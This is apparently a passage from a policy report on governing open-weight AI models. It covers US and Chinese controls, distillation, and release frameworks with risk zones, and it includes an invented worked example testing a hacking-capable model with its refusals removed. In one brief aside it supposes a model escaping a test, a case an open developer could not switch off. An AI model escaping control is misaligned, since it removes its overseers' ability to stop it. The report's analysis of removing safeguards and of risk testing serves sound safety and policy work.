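The same comparison weakens the case for the directive. If Anthropic's tests were right, the foreign hackers the government wanted to stop could get the same help from a Chinese model. Meanwhile, Fable's lawful users lost access for 19 days. A government gains little by withdrawing a closed model when an open-weight model can already do what alarmed it, though it would gain much more if the closed model were months ahead.

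The directive has also created work for companies not involved in the incident. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns AI developers and their customers that they may need controls to determine their users' nationality. Fortune mentions the continuing risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models whenever it sees fit.

### China's position on openness

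The Chinese government could almost certainly stop its companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Many people abroad concluded that it would not stop publication after Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Webster disagrees with that reading. The second of the four views on AI development that Xi offered called for awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and he ended by urging better measures against loss of control.

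Webster concludes that Chinese officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, since China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He considers it entirely possible that a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests will change it. GLM-5.3's weights came out eleven days after his article.

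### The draft export controls of October

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the additions include large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

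A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV explained the draft on 22 October. Exporting a model trained on what China classes as "core data" would be banned, and exporting one trained on less sensitive "important data" would be restricted, whatever its size. A large model would also fall under the controls if it met any one of these conditions:

- its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP;
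- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

Kimi K3 and the largest version of Qwen3.8 both exceed the size limit. The ranking test has an advantage over a fixed computation threshold because it adjusts as frontier models improve. But if American companies released several better models in quick succession, a Chinese model could drop out of the top ten and no longer meet this condition while remaining just as dangerous. Which models met the condition would also depend heavily on who compiled the ranking and which tests they used.

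According to the same account, companies could still offer restricted models to foreigners through an API, an app or a web page. The American directive on Fable, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using a model online even though the weights never left Anthropic. China's approach deals better with irreversibility, because it restricts the release of weights, which nobody can undo. It also suits China commercially, because foreigners who use a model online remain customers of a Chinese company.

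The account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had already registered and had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this. If it is true, publishing weights counts as an export that requires registration, and both companies obtained approval within six days of the announcement. That speed suggests that officials wanted to reassure the industry more than to examine particular models, so it is poor evidence of how long approval would take for a model with alarming test results.

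The draft did not prevent the next big release, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched the day after the explanation appeared. Moonshot published the weights while the comment period was still open. The controls were only a proposal at the time, so the release is weak evidence of what they would do in force. A registration requirement could lengthen the wait between a model's launch and the release of its weights, or lead a company to keep its largest model online only.

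Like the American and European measures, the controls would not affect copies already abroad, but they could cut off later versions. That would matter a great deal to businesses that expect regular improvements. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the consequences could be even worse for start-ups and research institutions around the world than for the Chinese industry. Many of these start-ups and institutions chose Chinese open weights to avoid depending on Silicon Valley.

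### Chips and overseas data centres

The United States also tries to slow Chinese developers by limiting their supply of chips. These controls may delay a developer's next model, but they cannot affect a finished one, which anyone outside China can run on chips they already have.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse licences to export these chips to China. It now decides case by case, subject to conditions. According to Greenberg Traurig, guidance the bureau issued on 31 May confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a data centre in another country. The requirement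 dates from 2023.

The guidance affects new shipments more than existing computing power. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it does not require legitimate data centres to stop using or servicing chips. A licence requirement for shipping chips to a Chinese company also does not by itself stop that company from renting time on chips that someone else owns.

The controls' potential effect can be roughly estimated from the growth in computation used to train leading models, which Epoch AI put at four- to fivefold a year in 2024. At fourfold growth, a developer limited to half its rivals' computation would be six months behind them, and one limited to a quarter would be a year behind, if everything else were equal. Six months would be valuable, since it is about the whole lag UK AISI measured in hacking. But better methods and distillation can partly make up for missing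 chips, and Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without a new base model.

Chip shortages may encourage open release. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3, and Webster notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve their users and train new models with the chips they have. A developer short of chips can publish its model's weights and let foreign hosting companies supply the computing power. Chip controls could therefore delay Chinese models while making their developers more likely to release the weights.

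The rules also burden other businesses. Nvidia loses sales, exporters have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and a Chinese-owned business in Singapore needs a licence for chips even if it has no connection with frontier AI.

### Measures against distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House's science office promised to help American developers detect distillation and share information about it, and to look for ways to hold offenders accountable, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Three months later Kratsios, who heads the office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

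Fable had been available to the public for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, three in June before the directive and fifteen in July. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers and trained on them that quickly, especially late in post-training, but it would be hard to attribute most of K3's ability to those 18 days.

Stopping distillation could lengthen the lag of developers who rely on it, but only if closed developers catch it while it is happening. Once a company has trained on the answers and published the weights, closing its accounts does not affect that model, though sanctions can still punish the company and perhaps deter others. To detect distillation in time, closed developers have to monitor customers more closely and verify more of their identities. A business that sends millions of ordinary requests can look much like a rival collecting training data, so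 some honest customers will face questions, limits or a suspended account.

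## Proposed procedures for deciding on a release

Governments have mostly left developers to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Several recent proposals would replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with a procedure. The developer would test the model, compare the results with limits set in advance, and choose how widely to release it. This could help enforcement, because a regulator can more easily check whether a company followed its own written steps than whether it showed good judgement.

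The most detailed procedure for open weights is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It adapts a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, much of which assumes that a developer can still monitor or withdraw a model after launch. The new version covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier.

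### From a list of risks to a zone

The developer first lists what could go wrong, including deliberate misuse and accidents, such as a flaw in one popular model that spreads to every product built on it. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That omission is debatable because nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model can switch it off if it escapes from a test.

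Next, the developer sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. The lines depend on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model too dangerous to publish today could therefore become acceptable once defenders have fixed enough software.

The developer then tests the model and the versions other people could make from it. Testing includes fine-tuning copies for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and comparing the results with those of existing models and tools. Under the framework, the developer should also run new tests after important changes, so Z.ai could not have reused GLM-5.2's results for GLM-5.3.

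The results put the model in one of three zones, which determine how the developer may release it.

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if someone modifies the model for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions | Release in stages, give access only to vetted users, or offer the model as a hosted service |
| Red | Crosses a red line | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

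The Shanghai AI Laboratory used red and yellow lines to assess seven kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A closed developer can manage risks between the yellow and red lines through controls on its own service, but the developer of an open-weight model has to limit access to the weights.

### Why open weights need wider margins

Concordia AI and Z.ai ask for a lower limit on dangerous abilities, because publication gives every kind of attacker the same access. They also ask for a wider margin of uncertainty around the estimated risk.

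An open developer has to estimate the risk from many possible versions of its model, most of which nobody has built yet, while a closed developer has to assess only the one system it runs. An attacker may not need to collect harmful examples for fine-tuning, because the model can write them. A tampering test also shows only what one team achieved, and a better-funded team might achieve more.

The framework gives no numbers for the limits or the margins, so two developers could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the same weakness in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refer to a real concern about biological weapons but are too vague to enforce consistently.

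### Tiered release and attacker profiles

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. They are the researchers at the Centre for Future Generations who criticised OpenAI for judging gpt-oss without external oversight. They want government AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as biology and chemical weapons to set the limits and testing methods together. Most models could stay open. For riskier ones, a developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data, or let people experiment in a protected environment without receiving the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

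Verified downloads are the weaker of these two protections, as the leak of LLaMA showed. Experts may also disagree about the limits. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI could not yet create such a weapon without considerable human expertise, but RAND treated the danger as much more urgent. The two reports focused on different kinds of AI.

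The third proposal, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is a master's project by James Q. Zhang at Tsinghua University. He wants developers to describe the attacker they have in mind before they test a model. A profile covers six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, for a total of 29 levels.

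Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers and found that many used undefined phrases such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". At least three did not describe an attacker. Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. These details affect how a model should be tested. A microbiology graduate with a university laboratory but less than $1,000 may mainly need help with planning, while a criminal gang may need information about its targets. The attacker's budget also determines how many attempts an evaluator should allow the model.

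| Proposal | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | The developer | Tests of the most dangerous modified versions, and comparison with existing models |
| Özcan and colleagues | The developer, within limits set by safety institutes and experts | A documented argument that release is safe |
| Zhang | Left open, but an independent body audits the tests | Results for an attacker described in advance |

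The proposals also differ on what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Concordia AI and Z.ai would suspend a release when a model crosses a red line, so a developer could still publish if tests find no clear danger. Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before release. That standard may be impossible to meet. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If read strictly, the rule could block the open release of every frontier model.

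### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron, which is good at hacking and has weak safeguards. Heron and all its test results, limits and repair times are invented.

The developer is most worried about break-ins at small companies. It takes one of Zhang's examples as the likely attacker: a gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million and up to a week to spend. The gang can build software around a model but cannot change its weights. However, a more skilled group could remove Heron's refusals and post the result online, so the developer has to assume that the gang will use a modified version.

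Before testing, the developer sets the yellow line at a 10% success rate for attacks on a simulated company network and the red line at 30%. It then makes 100 attempts with each of these versions:

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Heron as a hosted service, with filters | 2 |
| Heron's weights, unmodified | 12 |
| Heron with its refusals removed | 15 |
| Heron with further hacking training and better tools | 24 |
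| Best existing open-weight model, improved in the same way | 16 |

As a hosted service, Heron is in the green zone. Its most dangerous modified version succeeds 24% of the time, which is in the yellow zone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 33% and crosses the red line. The developer makes 300 more attempts and gets the same success rate. The interval shrinks to between 20% and 28%, so Heron now appears to be in the yellow zone.

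But more attempts cannot show what a better team could do with the weights. If the developer added ten percentage points to allow for that, Heron would be in the red zone. Concordia AI and Z.ai say that uncertainty should affect the decision, but they don't say how large the allowance should be.

Comparing Heron with the existing model gives an estimate of marginal risk. Suppose alarms limit the gang to three independent attempts on each company. Its chance of getting into a given company at least once is 41% with the existing model and 56% with Heron. Publishing Heron would make a noticeable difference, although the gang is already dangerous without it.

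Suppose the developer settles on yellow. It keeps the weights private and gives software companies and security teams early access. They find 400 serious flaws, and every 30 days they repair half of those that remain.

| Head start for defenders | Flaws not yet repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| 14 days | 289 |
| 30 days | 200 |
| 60 days | 100 |
| 90 days | 50 |

A two-week delay, like Z.ai's with GLM-5.3, would leave nearly three quarters of the flaws open. After 90 days, the developer installs the available repairs on its test networks and makes 400 more attempts with the most dangerous version. This time 24 (6%) succeed, with an interval of 4% to 9%. Heron is now in the green zone, and the developer publishes the weights.

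A hospital that needs nine months to install the repairs would still face roughly the original 24%. The final decision therefore depends on whether the developer chooses test networks like those of a well-run software company or those of a hospital with old equipment.

### Who checks the developer's decision

Concordia AI and Z.ai reserve their most demanding checks, including a third-party audit, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Since open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones, almost none would have needed this audit. GLM-5.3 would not have needed it, because it was still behind Mythos 5 at hacking. Their framework also lists access for outside auditors as an option for yellow-zone models, but the developer decides whether a model is in that zone.

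Z.ai also has an interest in a procedure that its own conduct satisfies. The framework cites the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staging, although Z.ai had announced the approximate date for the weights before it finished testing. Concordia AI is not a neutral judge of Z.ai either. In August, three months before the two organisations published the framework together, a Concordia AI researcher said the delay showed that risk management in China was "becoming more sophisticated", according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

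Zhang proposes a two-stage independent audit. An outside body would first check that a developer's policy fully describes its likely attackers. Then, for each new frontier model, it would check that the tests match that description. It would put the attacker profiles and test results in a public registry, leaving out dangerous details, so that a developer could not quietly switch to testing against a weaker attacker after seeing bad results. But the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its plan. Zhang leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could pass the audit and still publish a dangerous model.

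Outsiders already grade developers' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such scores measure what companies have promised and provide little evidence of whether they keep those promises.

Existing law could make the promises more binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer wrote the three zones and its own numerical limits into its framework, the state could seek a penalty for publishing a red-zone model. The EU's AI Office could compare the same limits with the company's risk assessments. Either authority would have a stronger case against a company that had written down its limits before the tests, so companies may prefer to keep their limits vague.

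### How long checking takes

A check as long as CAISI's 25-day assessment of GLM-5.2 would fit into Heron's 90-day head start. Testing modified versions thoroughly would take longer, because someone has to train them first.

Z.ai releases about one new model every two months, however, so with a 90-day wait the next version would be ready before the developer had published the previous one. Retesting only the abilities that changed would save some time, and a developer could also choose not to release the weights of minor versions. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the American developer of the Inkling models, accepts that the stages of a release have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

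Thinking Machines also suggests adding a stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Defenders could adapt the model to their own work, while the developer watched for misuse and could revoke access. This would give the public many of the benefits of openness during a long wait for the weights.

No developer can run these checks on every version people make after a model is published. Casper and colleagues report that even Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break its rules, and that tests involving further training are particularly expensive to run on thousands of models.

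### When a rival publishes first

Suppose that on day 40 of the head start, with 159 of the 400 flaws still open, a foreign company publishes a model as capable as Heron. Attackers can use the rival's model, so withholding Heron no longer protects much, and Heron's developer loses customers while it waits. If the developer judges Heron only by its marginal risk, it can publish immediately, and the least cautious company would then determine when the others release.

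The delay would still have given defenders time to repair 241 flaws, and the first model to reach a dangerous level has no such rival. Thinking Machines pointed to rival models when it published Inkling in July. Its own tests, the findings of four outside organisations and the results from a version trained to comply with harmful requests all indicated that Inkling added little to what people could already download. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a model behind the frontier. Because small risks can add up, Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to review the total periodically, but they do not say what level should make developers stop.

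Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to agree on common standards. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, took part in the November framework, which is a modest sign that this might be possible. However, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not help write it, and nothing obliges even Z.ai to follow it. The Chinese government might also apply pressure. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter regulation might be near, and the ministries proposed their export controls three months later.

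### What a small developer could afford

Some of the tests are cheap. Running GLM-5.2 on UK AISI's simulated network costs about $46 an attempt at the advertised price, so 400 attempts would cost $18,400. Training the most dangerous possible version of a model costs far more. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget for this with gpt-oss, and a small company may not have that much to spend even on the model itself.

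Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, which would cover most small developers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with inexpensive methods such as multiple-choice tests. If a model lacks the basic knowledge a task requires, the developer may be able to rule out a serious risk and stop there. Stopping there is riskier with open weights, because further training can add abilities that the early tests did not find, as it did with GLM-5.2.

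These procedures are harder to apply to a small company that adapts someone else's frontier model and wants to publish the result. It may have neither the money for worst-case training nor a hosted service on which to give defenders early access. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that controlled access requires continuing investment and monitoring, and expect developers who value openness to pay for it. A hosting company could provide the early access, and a government institute could run the most expensive tests, though small developers might then have to wait while the institute tests models from OpenAI and Google.
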